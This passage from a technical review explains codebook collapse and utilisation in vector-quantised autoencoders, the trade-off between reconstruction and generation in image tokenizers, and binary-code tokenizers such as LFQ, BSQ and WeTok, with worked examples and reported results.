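The photograph's quantisation error has also risen, from 0.02 to 0.32. That makes the straight-through estimator less accurate, since it copies the gradient across a wider gap. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in a follow-up, *NSVQ*, that these inaccurate gradients cause more drift, so the process reinforces itself. They tested the role of drift by multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. With ordinary VQ, a faster encoder drifted more, inputs switched entries more often, and most of the codebook fell out of use. When they also updated unchosen entries and replaced unused ones, drift and switching still increased, but codebook use stayed nearly stable. Drift therefore leaves entries unused when the codebook can't keep up with the encoder. The test is weaker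 evidence that quantisation error in turn increases drift.

Codebook use also depends on where the codes start relative to the encoder outputs. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated encoder outputs as points in one disc and codes as points in another of the same size. The outputs selected 2 per cent of the codes when the discs were far apart and all of them when the discs were aligned. But even when Lu and colleagues fitted a codebook by k-means to the outputs of a fully trained autoencoder, codebook use fell once VQ training began.

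### Effective rate

If a codebook has 1,024 entries but the encoder uses only 64 of them, equally often, each code carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits instead of log₂ 1,024 = 10. For a 32 × 32 grid of codes, the limit falls from 10,240 bits per image to 6,144.

When use is uneven, the effective rate is the entropy H of the codes. Researchers often report this as perplexity, 2^H, which is the number of equally used codes that would carry the same information. They also report utilisation, the share of entries that the encoder chooses at least once. Utilisation can be high even when perplexity is low. If the encoder uses all 1,024 entries but picks from the same 64 in 99 per cent of cases, utilisation is 100 per cent, but the effective rate is only about 6.1 bits and the perplexity about 70, assuming equal use within the 64 and within the other 960.

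On ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, Fang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 361 for plain VQ with 16,384 codebook entries and 337 with 100,000. The maximum rate rose from 14 to 16.6 bits per code, but the effective rate fell from 8.5 to 8.4.

A low effective rate isn't always a fault, because some inputs contain little to describe. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports code usage for telescope images, with 4,375 codes available. Patches of empty sky used 356 codes with a perplexity of 5.2, or 2.4 bits. Patches containing a star or galaxy used only 237 codes, but with a perplexity of 28.2, or 4.8 bits. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) found that adding white noise to the input reduced entropy by about 1 to 4.4 bits in most of the speech codecs tested. The effective rate therefore depends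 on the inputs as well as the codebook.

### Keeping codes in use

A common remedy is to *restart dead codes*, a technique that *DES-JEPA* (2026) traces to VQ-VAE-2 and the music generator Jukebox. If an entry's running count of assigned encoder outputs falls below a threshold, the method overwrites the entry with a random encoder output from the current batch. *Flow-Matching-Based Protein Structure Tokenizer Made Efficient and Easy* (2026) also resets the count to a value above the threshold, which gives the new entry time to accumulate assignments before it can be overwritten again.

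Another approach moves the whole codebook through a *shared transformation*. SimVQ freezes the entries and multiplies all of them by one learned matrix, so a gradient for any chosen code changes the matrix and moves every other code too. The drawback is that codes can't move independently. In one dimension the matrix is a single number w, so frozen entries at 1, 2 and 3 can only become w, 2w and 3w, which can't fit clusters at 1, 2 and 10. TransVQ, from *Beyond Stationarity*, replaces the matrix with a small transformer that can move codes more freely. On photographs of faces, with a codebook of about 9,000 entries, both methods used every code. TransVQ had an rFID of 13.70 and SimVQ 14.37. (rFID measures the distance between the statistics of real and reconstructed images, so lower is better.)

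NS-VQ, from the same paper, *passes encoder drift on to unchosen codes*. For an encoder output z, it moves each unchosen code c in proportion to

exp(−‖z − c‖²/2σ²) × (z − c)

The idea is that inputs with similar encoder outputs tend to drift together, so a code near z probably needs to move as well. With z = (0.9, 0.2) and 2σ² = 1, the weights on the gaps are 0.23 for (0, 1), 0.11 for (0, −1) and 0.03 for (−1, 0). After each pass through the data, 2σ² shrinks by a tenth, so the rule gradually becomes ordinary VQ again. NS-VQ scored 14.01 on the faces. On ImageNet it was slightly worse than SimVQ, at 0.561 against 0.551, while TransVQ reached 0.432.

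The follow-up method, confusingly named NSVQ, combines a similar rule with restarts and later freezes the encoder, which ends the drift. With 65,536 codes on ImageNet, plain VQ used 1.4 per cent of them and had an rFID of 3.74. Updating unchosen codes raised use to 99.1 per cent and lowered rFID to 2.58. Restarts lowered it further to 2.24, and the full method lowered it to 2.10. SimVQ also used every code but had an rFID of 2.39.

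*Distribution matching* trains the codes to have the same distribution as the encoder outputs. Fang and colleagues add a loss term for the distance between the two distributions, calculated from their means and covariances. In one dimension, the squared distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The term's gradient goes only to the codebook and moves every code, including those that no input selected. With 100,000 codes on ImageNet, adding the term raised the perplexity from 337 to 93,265, or from 8.4 to 16.5 bits, and cut the reconstruction error by 24 per cent.

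Zeng and Shi's FlowVQ is designed to use all its codes equally often. It spreads points evenly through a Gaussian distribution, then uses a second learned network to map them to codes in the region where the encoder's outputs lie, with more codes where the outputs are denser. On small photographs, its codes carried 13.97 of a possible 14 bits.

### All the codes, but few of the dimensions

A network can use every code even though its encoder's outputs vary almost entirely along a few dimensions. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, studied WavTokenizer, a speech codec whose encoder produces 512 numbers at each position. WavTokenizer used all 4,096 of its codes, but its effective dimension, the number of directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance in the encoder's outputs, was only 4. For VQGAN, the effective dimension was between 2 and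 5, out of 256.

Such a collapse leaves an error that a larger codebook can't remove. Suppose the data vary independently in two directions, with variances of 4 and 1, and all the codes lie along the first. The decoder gets no information about the second direction, so the average squared error can't fall below 1. For Gaussian data, the lowest possible error at R bits is 4 × 2^(−2R) + 1, which is 1.016 at 4 bits and just above 1 at 10 bits. If the codes cover both directions, the minimum is 4 × 2^(−R), which is 0.25 at 4 bits and 0.004 at 10.

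Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model. Without quantisation, an autoencoder learns directions roughly one after another, starting with those of greatest variance. An ideal quantiser with few bits allocates them to the directions in which the encoder's output varies most, and encodes nothing about any direction whose variance is below a threshold.

In the example, suppose quantisation starts at 4 bits when the encoder's output has reached its full variance of 4 in the first direction but only 0.01 in the second. The second direction is below the threshold of 4 × 2^(−8) = 0.016, so the quantiser drops it and the decoder can't learn to use it. The straight-through gradient still pushes the encoder to enlarge it, but the commitment loss pulls the output back towards the code, which is zero in that direction. In the model these two effects cancel exactly, and the variance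 in the second direction stays at 0.01 for the rest of training.

Adding codes lowers the threshold, but slowly when there are many directions to cover. In a simulation with 64 directions, increasing the codebook from 10 to 18 bits, which gives 256 times as many codes, raised the number of surviving directions from 3 to 5. Restarting dead codes doesn't recover lost directions, because the replacements are copies of encoder outputs that already lack them.

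Zhao and colleagues propose first training the encoder and decoder as a plain autoencoder, which gives the weaker directions time to grow. If the second direction in the example has reached 0.1 before quantisation starts, the threshold is about 0.04 and the direction survives. After this stage, they fit a codebook by k-means and continue with ordinary VQ training and restarts. Earlier work had also delayed quantisation, but without connecting it to lost dimensions.

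They compared three versions of VQGAN on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, giving each 100,000 training steps in total. The continuous phase took up 40,000 of these in the version shown here:

| Codes | Training | Codes used, % | Effective dimension of codebook | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | plain VQ | 82.7 | 2 | 87.8 |
| 1,024 | k-means start and restarts | 100.0 | 3 | 74.2 |
| 1,024 | continuous first | 100.0 | 19 | 61.3 |
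| 65,536 | plain VQ | 2.2 | 2 | 83.6 |
| 65,536 | k-means start and restarts | 47.0 | 5 | 67.9 |
| 65,536 | continuous first | 97.0 | 18 | 43.9 |

Enlarging the codebook from 1,024 to 65,536 codes lowered rFID by 6 points with restarts alone and by 17 with the continuous phase. On the full ImageNet dataset with 16,384 codes, the best continuous phase raised the effective dimension from 5 to 16 and lowered rFID from 7.07 to 5.35. The theory assumes linear networks and Gaussian data, but its upper limit on the number of surviving dimensions held in all 24 VQGAN settings tested.

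For WavTokenizer, the continuous phase improved PESQ, an automatic score of speech quality, by 11 to 14 per cent with 8,192 and 16,384 codes. With 4,096 codes, the most striking example of dimensional collapse, it raised the effective dimension from 4 to 11, but PESQ fell slightly, from 2.34 to about 2.28. A 12-bit code can give 3 bits to each of 4 directions but barely 1 bit to each of 11, so the precision lost in each direction probably offset what the extra directions added. Zhao and colleagues ran each WavTokenizer setting only once, so small differences may be chance.

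The effective dimension of a codebook can also be misleadingly high. When Zhao and colleagues removed the commitment loss from VQGAN without adding restarts, the effective dimension was about 250, but nearly all the codes were unused and still at their random starting positions, and the reconstructions were much worse.

### What full utilisation proves

Full utilisation shows only that the encoder used every code at least once on the test data. High perplexity is stronger evidence that the codes carry information about the input. If the encoder always gives the same code for the same input, the entropy of a single code equals the information it carries about that input, though this may not be the information the decoder needs.

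Fang and colleagues compared two codebooks of 4,096 entries on identical encoder outputs. Plain VQ used 38.2 per cent of its codes. The running-average update used 99.9 per cent, spread use more evenly, and carried about half a bit more per code. But its quantisation error was larger and its rFID was worse, at 1.69 against 1.25.

Perplexity measured at each position also doesn't detect repetition between positions. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026) gives the example of sequences of the form (a, a, b), where a and b can each be any code. With 1,024 equally likely codes, every position has full utilisation and an entropy of 10 bits, but the whole sequence carries 20 bits rather than 30, because the second code repeats the first.

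None of these studies tested whether people can read the codes. Reviving unused entries probably makes the codes harder for a reader to tell apart, since many more of them are in use.

Using every code doesn't guarantee better generation either. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues trained the same image generator on several tokenizers with 65,536 codes and measured the distance between the statistics of real and generated images. SimVQ had used all its codes in the reconstruction tests and plain VQGAN only 1.4 per cent, but SimVQ scored slightly worse, at 20.11 compared with 19.57.

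## Image tokenizers: why better reconstruction can give worse generation

An image generator that works with discrete codes has two parts. The tokenizer is an autoencoder that turns each image into a sequence of codes and back, and a second network learns to produce such sequences. Researchers usually train the tokenizer first and judge it by how well it reconstructs images, because the full system can only generate images that the tokenizer's decoder can produce. But a tokenizer that keeps more detail also leaves more for the second network to predict, so the generated images can get worse.

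### The VQGAN recipe

Most of these tokenizers follow VQGAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer introduced in 2020. It keeps the codebook of the VQ-VAE but changes how training measures a good reconstruction. In the version that Ramanujan and colleagues train, the loss is

L = L_VQ + L_pixel + L_perceptual + 0.5 × L_GAN

L_VQ combines the codebook and commitment terms, and L_pixel is the squared error in the pixels. L_perceptual compares a trained vision network's representations of the original and the reconstruction, which matches human judgements of similarity more closely than comparing pixels does. L_GAN comes from the network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. Unlike the pixel and perceptual terms, it doesn't compare the reconstruction with its original. If the codes don't specify the exact texture of a dog's fur, squared error favours a blurry average, while L_GAN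 rewards the decoder for generating plausible hairs.

The second network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. In training it receives the image's class label, such as "golden retriever", followed by the codes row by row, and it learns to give each true next code a high probability. Generation then works as in the VQ-VAE, but most systems add classifier-free guidance, which runs the transformer with and without the label and amplifies the difference. If a code's score is ℓ_c with the label and ℓ_u without it, the system samples using the score ℓ_u + α(ℓ_c − ℓ_u). With α = 2 the label has twice its normal effect on the score, which makes images more typical of their class and less varied.

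A common setting turns a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of codes from a codebook of 16,384 entries. The rate is then at most

256 × log₂ 16,384 = 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits

A raw 256 × 256 photograph has 256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits, about 440 times as many as its VQGAN code. The 2017 VQ-VAE compressed its photographs only about 43 times, so a VQGAN decoder has to generate far more detail that is missing from the code.

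Researchers score the whole system by gFID, which works like rFID but uses generated images in place of reconstructions. Again, lower is better.

### The trade between rate, distortion and prediction

Ramanujan and colleagues tested how the best tokenizer depends on the transformer. The transformer's average loss on the codes splits into two parts:

loss = H(codes) + KL(true distribution ‖ model's distribution)

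A larger or better-trained transformer can reduce the KL divergence, but not the entropy H. Raising the rate lets the tokenizer reduce distortion, but it usually raises the entropy too. A strong transformer can handle the higher entropy, but a weak one makes more mistakes on finer codes, and these mistakes can degrade the generated images more than the extra detail improves them.

They trained transformers with 52 to 775 million parameters on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training runs lasted from 15,000 to 2.25 million steps. All the tokenizers in the codebook comparison produced 256 codes per image. The largest codebook, with 131,072 entries (the "131k" codebook), clearly gave the best reconstruction. Its rFID, where lower is better, was 1.72, compared with 2.21 for 16,384 entries and about 3.0 for 1,024.

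The ranking for generation depended on the computing budget. At about 10¹⁵ training operations, the 1k codebook beat the 131k one by 5 to 10 points of gFID. The 131k codebook overtook it near 10¹⁷ and was ahead at 10¹⁸, because the transformer had become good enough that the 1k codebook's poor reconstructions limited the quality of its images. The 16k codebook matched or beat both at almost every budget.

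The paper's compute budgets are probably too low. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per code puts the smallest run at about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 256 times the published figure. The same factor seems to be missing from every budget, so the comparison between codebooks still holds.

The number of codes per image showed a similar pattern. Ramanujan and colleagues fed larger versions of the photographs to the same tokenizer, which produced 400 or 576 codes instead of 256. Small transformers used compute most efficiently with fewer codes, while larger ones could make use of more. The 256-code version was the most efficient until gFID fell to about 2.5, when the quality of its reconstructions limited further improvement. These results reflect both the difficulty of predicting more codes and the extra computation needed to process longer sequences.

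### Why large codebooks are easier to predict than they look

Enlarging the codebook from 1,024 entries to 131,072 adds at most 7 bits per code, yet it affected generation less than lengthening the sequence did. To find out why, Ramanujan and colleagues measured the entropy of the codes across ImageNet, overall and at each of the 256 positions. As the codebook grew, the overall entropy kept rising, but the average entropy at a single position levelled off because the codes had become specialised by position.

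For example, suppose an image has two positions, top and bottom, and both use the same two equally common codes. The entropy is 1 bit overall and 1 bit at each position. If four equally common codes replace them, two used only at the top and two only at the bottom, the overall entropy rises to 2 bits, but the entropy at each position is still 1 bit. The transformer receives the position as input, so predicting the code is no harder than before.

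Entropy was highest near the centre of the image and lowest at the edges. This specialisation helps the transformer. It may also make the codes harder to read, since two codes could describe the same texture in different places, but the experiment didn't test that.

Large codebooks only help if training keeps their entries in use. This probably explains why VQ lost to finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) in earlier tests with large codebooks but beat it in both reconstruction and generation in Ramanujan and colleagues' tests. Their VQ also kept improving beyond 100,000 entries. They reduce the encoder's output from 256 numbers to 8 before the lookup, which compares directions rather than distances, and raise the learning rate over a long warm-up. Without the warm-up, rFID stopped improving at 2.1 and codebook use stopped growing.

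### Causally regularised tokenization

The transformer predicts codes in a fixed order, but an ordinary tokenizer takes no account of that order. Causally regularised tokenization (CRT), which Ramanujan and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for outputs that are hard to predict from the ones before them:

L_CRT = Σ_i ‖z_i − f(z_1, …, z_{i−1})‖²

Here z_i is the encoder's output at position i before quantisation, and f is a small two-layer transformer trained alongside the tokenizer. The gradient reaches the encoder as well as f, so the encoder learns to produce sequences that f can continue. If two encodings of a patch of grass decode about equally well, the penalty favours the one that is easier to predict from the preceding outputs. Ramanujan and colleagues found that predicting the codes themselves, though more direct, was unstable because the codes change too much during training.

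An encoder could eliminate the penalty by giving the same output everywhere, which would tell the decoder nothing. The reconstruction losses prevent that, but the two aims do conflict, and rFID worsened from 2.21 to 2.36. Generation improved at every model size:

| Transformer parameters | gFID, ordinary tokenizer | gFID, CRT |
|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 4.90 | 4.34 |
| 211 million | 3.32 | 2.94 |
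| 340 million | 2.89 | 2.75 |
| 550 million | 2.77 | 2.55 |
| 740 million | 2.55 | 2.35 |

The small transformer adds 5 per cent to the compute needed to train the tokenizer, so the CRT version trains for 5 per cent fewer steps to keep the comparison fair. Transformers needed 1.5 to 3 times less compute to reach a given gFID with CRT codes.

The two tokenizers had the same codebook size, utilisation and entropy at each position, but the transformer's loss was lower at every position with CRT. Most of the reduction came towards the end of the sequence. With CRT, therefore, each code is just as varied on its own but depends more on the codes before it. The sequence as a whole probably carries less information, which would explain the worse reconstructions.

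Too much regularisation makes generation worse. With more than four layers in f, the loss of reconstruction quality outweighed the gain in predictability. The best penalty weight was about 4. A tuned version with 131,072 codebook entries, a larger decoder and longer training reached a gFID of 2.18 with a 775-million-parameter transformer. LlamaGen, a standard VQGAN-style generator, needed 3.1 billion parameters and 576 codes per image to reach the same score.

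The benefit is less certain outside ImageNet. At 740 million parameters, gFID improved from 2.53 to 2.22 on photographs of bedrooms, but stayed about the same on cats (5.31 and 5.32) and worsened from 2.56 to 2.76 on horses. gFID relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so it is noisier on other pictures. A version that uses features from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, improved clearly on horses but still not on cats.

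AliTok, from *Towards Sequence Modeling Alignment between Tokenizer and Autoregressive Model* (2025), pursues the same aim through the decoder. During tokenizer training, the decoder can't use later codes to reconstruct earlier parts of the sequence, so the encoder has to make codes depend on earlier ones rather than later ones. A second stage freezes the encoder and codebook and trains a decoder without this restriction, which recovers some image quality.

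### The trade-off in 2026

Newer tokenizers show the same conflict at much better scores. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the codebook size for one generator. As the codebook grew from 2,048 to 16,384 entries, rFID improved from 1.07 to 0.96 while gFID worsened from 3.20 to 4.08. Sequence length also had a best value, and going from 192 to 256 codes improved rFID from 1.08 to 1.02 but worsened gFID from 3.04 to 3.32.

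A bigger generator again reduced the penalty for a bigger codebook. After full training, a generator with 312 million parameters had a gFID of 1.74 with 4,096 codebook entries and 1.92 with 16,384. A generator with 644 million parameters, paired with a larger tokenizer, had scores of 1.48 and 1.51.

Chu and colleagues also showed that training a tokenizer to produce predictable codes can worsen both reconstruction and generation. They trained the tokenizer and the transformer together, letting the transformer's prediction loss change the codes directly. The transformer's accuracy rose from 11.8 to 30.2 per cent, but only because the encoder had stopped using about half the codebook. rFID worsened from 1.09 to 4.92 and gFID from 3.82 to 8.01. They then added a loss that decodes the transformer's predictions into pixels and compares them with the original image, so a predictable code helps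 only if it leads to the right image. With this extra loss, accuracy fell back to 11.9 per cent and gFID improved to 3.32.

Where the bits fall in the sequence matters, as well as how many there are. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* points out that about 20 bits are enough to tell ImageNet's 1.28 million training images apart, while two codes from a 16,384-entry codebook can carry 28. In practice, 96.6 per cent of the images had a first pair of codes that no other image shared. Each of these pairs has only one continuation in the training data, so the transformer gets little direct evidence of how else it could continue.

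The proposed solution is a codebook that grows along the sequence, from 2 entries at the first position to 16,384 at the last. This worsened rFID from 2.26 to 2.77 but improved gFID without guidance from 27.98 to 14.80. Part of the gain could come from using about a fifth fewer bits per image. In a comparison at closer rates, a uniform codebook of 8,192 entries (3,328 bits per image) and a growing one (3,209 bits) had similar rFIDs of 2.36 and 2.42, but the growing codebook had a gFID of 14.70, compared with 18.16 for the uniform one.

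It is also possible to choose more predictable codes without retraining the tokenizer. Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, keep the encoder, codebook and decoder fixed but replace the nearest-entry lookup with a search. For each image, the search looks for the string of codes k that minimises

reconstruction loss + (λ/n) × (−log₂ p(k))

where n is the number of codes and p(k) is the probability that an already trained transformer gives to the string. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they could separate the two terms. Searching for better reconstructions alone lowered gFID from 12.05 to 11.54, although the codes became harder to predict. Adding the second term with λ = 0.01 lowered it to 10.90 at nearly the same reconstruction quality. With λ = 0.03 the codes were still more predictable, but gFID rose again to 11.36.

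Better reconstruction helped here because the number of codes and the codebook stayed the same. On the full dataset, the search improved gFID from 6.90 to 5.77 after 100 passes through the data. Measured against held-out photographs, the gain was smaller, and after 300 passes there was none (6.09 with the search, 6.03 without), so the method may mainly speed up training.

Some of the largest recent gains came from changing how the transformer is trained. Normally the transformer learns to continue the codes of real images, but at generation it has to continue codes it has predicted itself. In *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace some of the true codes with the model's own predictions during training and count plausible alternatives as partly correct. They used an older, unmodified tokenizer with only 1,024 codebook entries,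 and gFID fell from 3.02 to 1.67 at 461 million parameters.

These are the guided scores for four systems with hard codes, where the rate is the maximum their codebooks allow:

| System | Bits per image | Generator parameters | rFID | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanujan and colleagues, tuned CRT | 4,352 | 775 million | 1.21 | 2.18 |
| *Taming the Entropy Cliff*, large version | about 2,750 | 684 million | 0.96 | 1.71 |
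| Jiang and colleagues | 2,560 | 461 million | 2.28 | 1.67 |
| Chu and colleagues | 3,072 | 312 million | 0.73 | 1.35 |

The tokenizer with the best reconstruction also has the best gFID, but the one with the worst reconstruction has the second-best. Chu and colleagues trained theirs to match the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and in a shorter test this improved rFID from 1.75 to 1.02 and gFID from 12.27 to 3.32. A system can therefore sometimes generate well despite poor reconstruction, and a better training method can improve both scores at once. Small differences between the best scores also mean little. Ramanujan and colleagues list a score of 1.78 for real validation photographs, so a model that scores 1.35 matches the reference statistics more closely than real photographs do, but this doesn't make its pictures more realistic.

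The link between the two scores is also weak outside ImageNet. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) found that reconstruction quality did not reliably predict generation quality for medical images. The discrete tokenizer with the most accurate reconstructions had a generation score of 0.37 (lower is better), while one of the two least accurate scored 0.33. The best continuous tokenizer scored 0.11, better than every discrete one.

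### Generating images by optimising codes

The more a tokenizer compresses an image, the more of the image the decoder has to supply. In the extreme case, a tokenizer would describe each image with a single code, and decoding a random code would generate a picture. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how close an existing tokenizer, TiTok, comes to this in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*. TiTok turns an image into 32 codes from a codebook of 4,096, or at most 384 bits. The codes form a list instead of a grid, so each can describe a property of the whole image.

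The method starts with a real photograph, the seed, and a text such as "a photo of a tiger". It encodes the photograph, decodes the codes, and uses CLIP to score how well the result matches the text. The straight-through estimator carries the gradient back through the quantisation step, and the method adjusts the vectors that determine the codes while leaving all network weights unchanged. After about 300 rounds, which take seven seconds on one graphics processor, the picture shows a tiger.

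With 1,000 random ImageNet photographs as seeds, the generated images reached a gFID of 8.2. This is well behind trained generators, but good for a system that never learned a prior over codes. The result depends partly on CLIP, which was trained on many captioned pictures, and on choosing seeds that already resemble the text. Starting from random codes also worked, though less well.

TiTok, with its discrete bottleneck, produced much more realistic images than a version with 32 continuous vectors. Its gFID was 15.1, compared with 33.2 for the continuous version (lower is better). Both were measured on 5,000 images, which gives higher values than the full test. The continuous version had a better CLIP score for matching the text, so the search had raised that score without making the pictures realistic. Lao Beyer and colleagues suggest that quantisation limits this. But when they skipped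 the quantisation step in a TiTok trained with it, gFID rose only to 17.1, so most of the difference seems to come from how the discrete tokenizer was trained, rather than from quantising during the search.

Tokenizers with lower rates also had better results. One with 32 codes scored 15.1 (lower is better), one with 128 codes and a codebook twice the size scored 22.3, and a VQGAN with a 16 × 16 grid scored 34.3. These tokenizers also differ in architecture, so compression may not be the only cause.

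In *Balancing Image Compression and Generation with Bootstrapped Tokenization* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a generator produces 64 "global" vectors, and the tokenizer predicts further "local" vectors from them before decoding. Because the local vectors are computed from the global ones, they can't add information about a particular image, but they move the work of filling in detail from the generator to the tokenizer. Compared with a similar tokenizer without local vectors, this one improved rFID from 0.88 to 0.66 and gFID from 1.78 to 1.56. However, it uses soft mixtures of codebook entries, so the 64 vectors are not a hard bottleneck and the result provides little evidence about discrete codes.

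### Reading codes by editing images

Lao Beyer and colleagues also tested whether particular positions in TiTok's list control particular properties of the image. They used CLIP to sort ImageNet photographs into groups, for example by lighting, and measured how much the average code vector at each position differed between groups. For several properties, a few positions differed more than the rest. They then tried all 4,096 codes at one position of an image and kept the one that changed the picture most. The changes mostly matched the property that the first test had linked to that position.

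The most direct test was to copy one code from a reference image into another image. This transferred background blur, lighting and sharpness to almost any target, even unrelated ones. A deliberately blurred image could be the reference for blur. Transferring an animal's pose worked only sometimes. In the continuous version of TiTok, properties were less closely tied to positions.

This is better evidence of a causal effect than the speech experiments gave, because the researchers set a code to a chosen value and got the change they expected. The same code also had a similar effect on unrelated pictures, which suggests some consistency. But they showed examples without reporting a success rate, and they did not compare the edits with random codes at the same position. They also did not test distinctness, so a reader may know that a position controls lighting without knowing how its 4,096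 possible codes differ.

Codes in a grid look harder to read. When Kubaty and colleagues ran their reconstruction search twice on a LlamaGen tokenizer from slightly different starting points, the two results were equally accurate but shared only 55 per cent of their codes. Many codes must therefore be interchangeable, at least when their neighbours change too. A code also affects patches other than the one it nominally describes, since about a third of the search's improvement over the ordinary lookup came in patches whose own code had not changed.

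## BitDance and other image models built on binary codes

A tokenizer with a learned codebook has to store a vector for every code, compare each encoder output with all of them, and keep them all in use. Binary codes need no such table, and d bits give 2^d codes. This has let designers go from tens of thousands of codes to 2^32, and in one case to 2^256. The hard part is then generation, because the model has to choose among that many codes at every position.

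### Quantising by sign

*Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) introduced lookup-free quantisation (LFQ) in MAGVIT-v2, a tokenizer for images and video. Each coordinate of the encoder's output z keeps only its sign, and the signs together give the code's number:

q(z_i) = sign(z_i)

index = Σ_i 2^(i−1) × [z_i > 0]

The bracket is 1 if the coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) becomes (1, −1, 1), which is code number 1 + 4 = 5.

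In this paper's tests with ordinary VQ, larger codebooks kept improving reconstructions, but generated images got worse once the codebook passed a certain size. With LFQ, both improved as the number of codes grew. Switching to LFQ improved rFID from 2.65 to 2.48, and adding more codes then improved it to 1.34, so most of the gain in reconstruction came from the additional codes.

There are no table entries to fall out of use, but a bit can still be wasted if its coordinate is positive for every input. Training therefore adds an entropy term:

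L_entropy = E[H(q(z))] − H(E[q(z)])

Here q(z) is a soft version of the quantiser, which gives each code c a probability proportional to exp(−τ‖c − z‖²). The first part is small when each input clearly belongs to one code. The second is large when the inputs as a whole are spread evenly over the codes. Suppose a single bit has probability 0.9 of being 1 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. The loss is 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits. If the probability is 0.9 for every input, the loss is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. In this form the loss is the negative of the mutual information between input and soft code, so minimising it raises the rate, whereas minimising the KL term of a VAE lowers it. *Open-MAGVIT2* (2024), a public reimplementation, reports that its tokenizer used all 2^18 = 262,144 codes.

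The second part of the loss uses a lot of memory because it needs the average probability of every code. *Infinity* (2024), which describes a text-to-image model of the same name, reports that LFQ took 53.7 gigabytes of memory at 18 bits and ran out of memory at 20 bits.

### Cheaper entropy terms

Zhao, Xiong and Krähenbühl (2024), in *Image and Video Tokenization with Binary Spherical Quantization*, reduced this cost. Binary spherical quantisation (BSQ) first scales the encoder's output v to length one, then takes signs and scales the result to length one as well:

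u = v/‖v‖

û = sign(u)/√d

Scaling the vector (0.9, 0.2) to length 1 gives (0.98, 0.22). Its code is (0.71, 0.71), and the squared distance between the two is 0.31. In d dimensions, this error is at most 2 − 2/√d. LFQ's error has no such limit, since LFQ would turn even an output of 10 into 1. A bounded error suits the straight-through estimator, which treats the vectors before and after quantisation as nearly the same.

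On the sphere, the soft probability of a code is a product of separate probabilities for its bits, σ(2τ c_i u_i), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The first part of the entropy term is then an exact sum over bits. For the second, Zhao and colleagues use an approximation:

H(E[q(u)]) ≈ Σ_i H(E[q(u_i)])

The work now grows with d instead of 2^d. In the memory test, BSQ used 32.4 gigabytes at every size from 16 to 64 bits. But the sum overstates the entropy when bits depend on each other. Two fair bits that always agree have one bit of entropy together, but the sum counts two, so this term doesn't penalise sending the same bit twice. Zhao and colleagues found the approximation stayed close to the true value in practice.

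*WeTok* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach between those of LFQ and BSQ. It divides the bits into groups and calculates the entropy exactly within each group. A group of eight bits, for example, has only 256 combinations. With 16 bits per code, two groups of eight gave better reconstructions than LFQ and much better ones than BSQ.

The most accurate version of WeTok encodes each photograph as a 32 × 32 grid of 64-bit codes, or 65,536 bits. Its rFID on ImageNet was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for FLUX-VAE, a leading continuous autoencoder whose output takes four times as much storage. FLUX-VAE had slightly better pixel accuracy, and it had the better rFID on a second set of photographs, at 1.35 against 1.43. The storage comparison slightly favours the discrete side because it counts 16 bits for every number in the continuous output, though a network may not use all that precision.

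Zhuang and colleagues also encoded and decoded the same image repeatedly. FLUX-VAE's output became badly degraded after enough rounds, while WeTok's eventually stopped changing. This is probably because WeTok reduces each latent value to its sign, which removes small errors before they can build up.

However, better reconstruction barely improved generation. On ImageNet with a 16 × 16 grid, WeTok had an rFID of 0.61, compared with 1.17 for Open-MAGVIT2. Generators with 1.5 billion parameters reached a gFID of 2.31 with WeTok's codes and 2.33 with Open-MAGVIT2's. With small generators, WeTok did slightly worse than Open-MAGVIT2.

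### Predicting each bit separately

A generator normally ends in a softmax layer, which assigns a probability to every possible code and needs a set of weights for each one. With 2^32 codes and an internal vector of 2,048 numbers, this layer would have 8.8 trillion weights. With 2^256 codes, about 10^77, it would be impossible to build. The earlier MAGVIT-v2 split its 18-bit codes into two halves, each with its own softmax over 512 values. Infinity instead uses a separate classifier for each bit, which requires about 131,000 weights for 32-bit codes.

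Infinity generates an image as a series of grids, from coarse to fine. Each grid encodes what the coarser ones left out, and the model predicts all the bits of a grid at once.

Bits are also more stable targets than code numbers. If a coordinate is close to zero, a tiny change in the photograph can flip its sign. Flipping the last coordinate changes the code's number by 2^(d−1), and a softmax treats the result as an unrelated code. With separate classifiers, the other d − 1 targets stay the same. At 16 bits, where a softmax still fits in memory, the separate classifiers had a gFID of 3.83 and the softmax had 4.49.

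The weakness of separate classifiers is that they ignore dependence between the bits of a code. Suppose that, given everything generated so far, two bits are always equal: 00 half the time and 11 half the time. The best each classifier can do is to give its bit a probability of 0.5. Sampling the bits separately then produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so half the pairs are ones that never occur in the data. The cost in bits rises too. A model of the pair needs −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, while the separate classifiers need −log₂(1/4) = 2. In general the extra cost is

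Σ_i H(b_i | context) − H(b_1, …, b_d | context)

A larger transformer doesn't remove this problem, because both classifiers in the example are already as good as they can be. If a 32-bit code consisted of 16 such pairs, only one sample in 65,536 would be a valid code. Predicting the bits one at a time would solve the problem exactly, but a single 256-bit code would take 256 steps.

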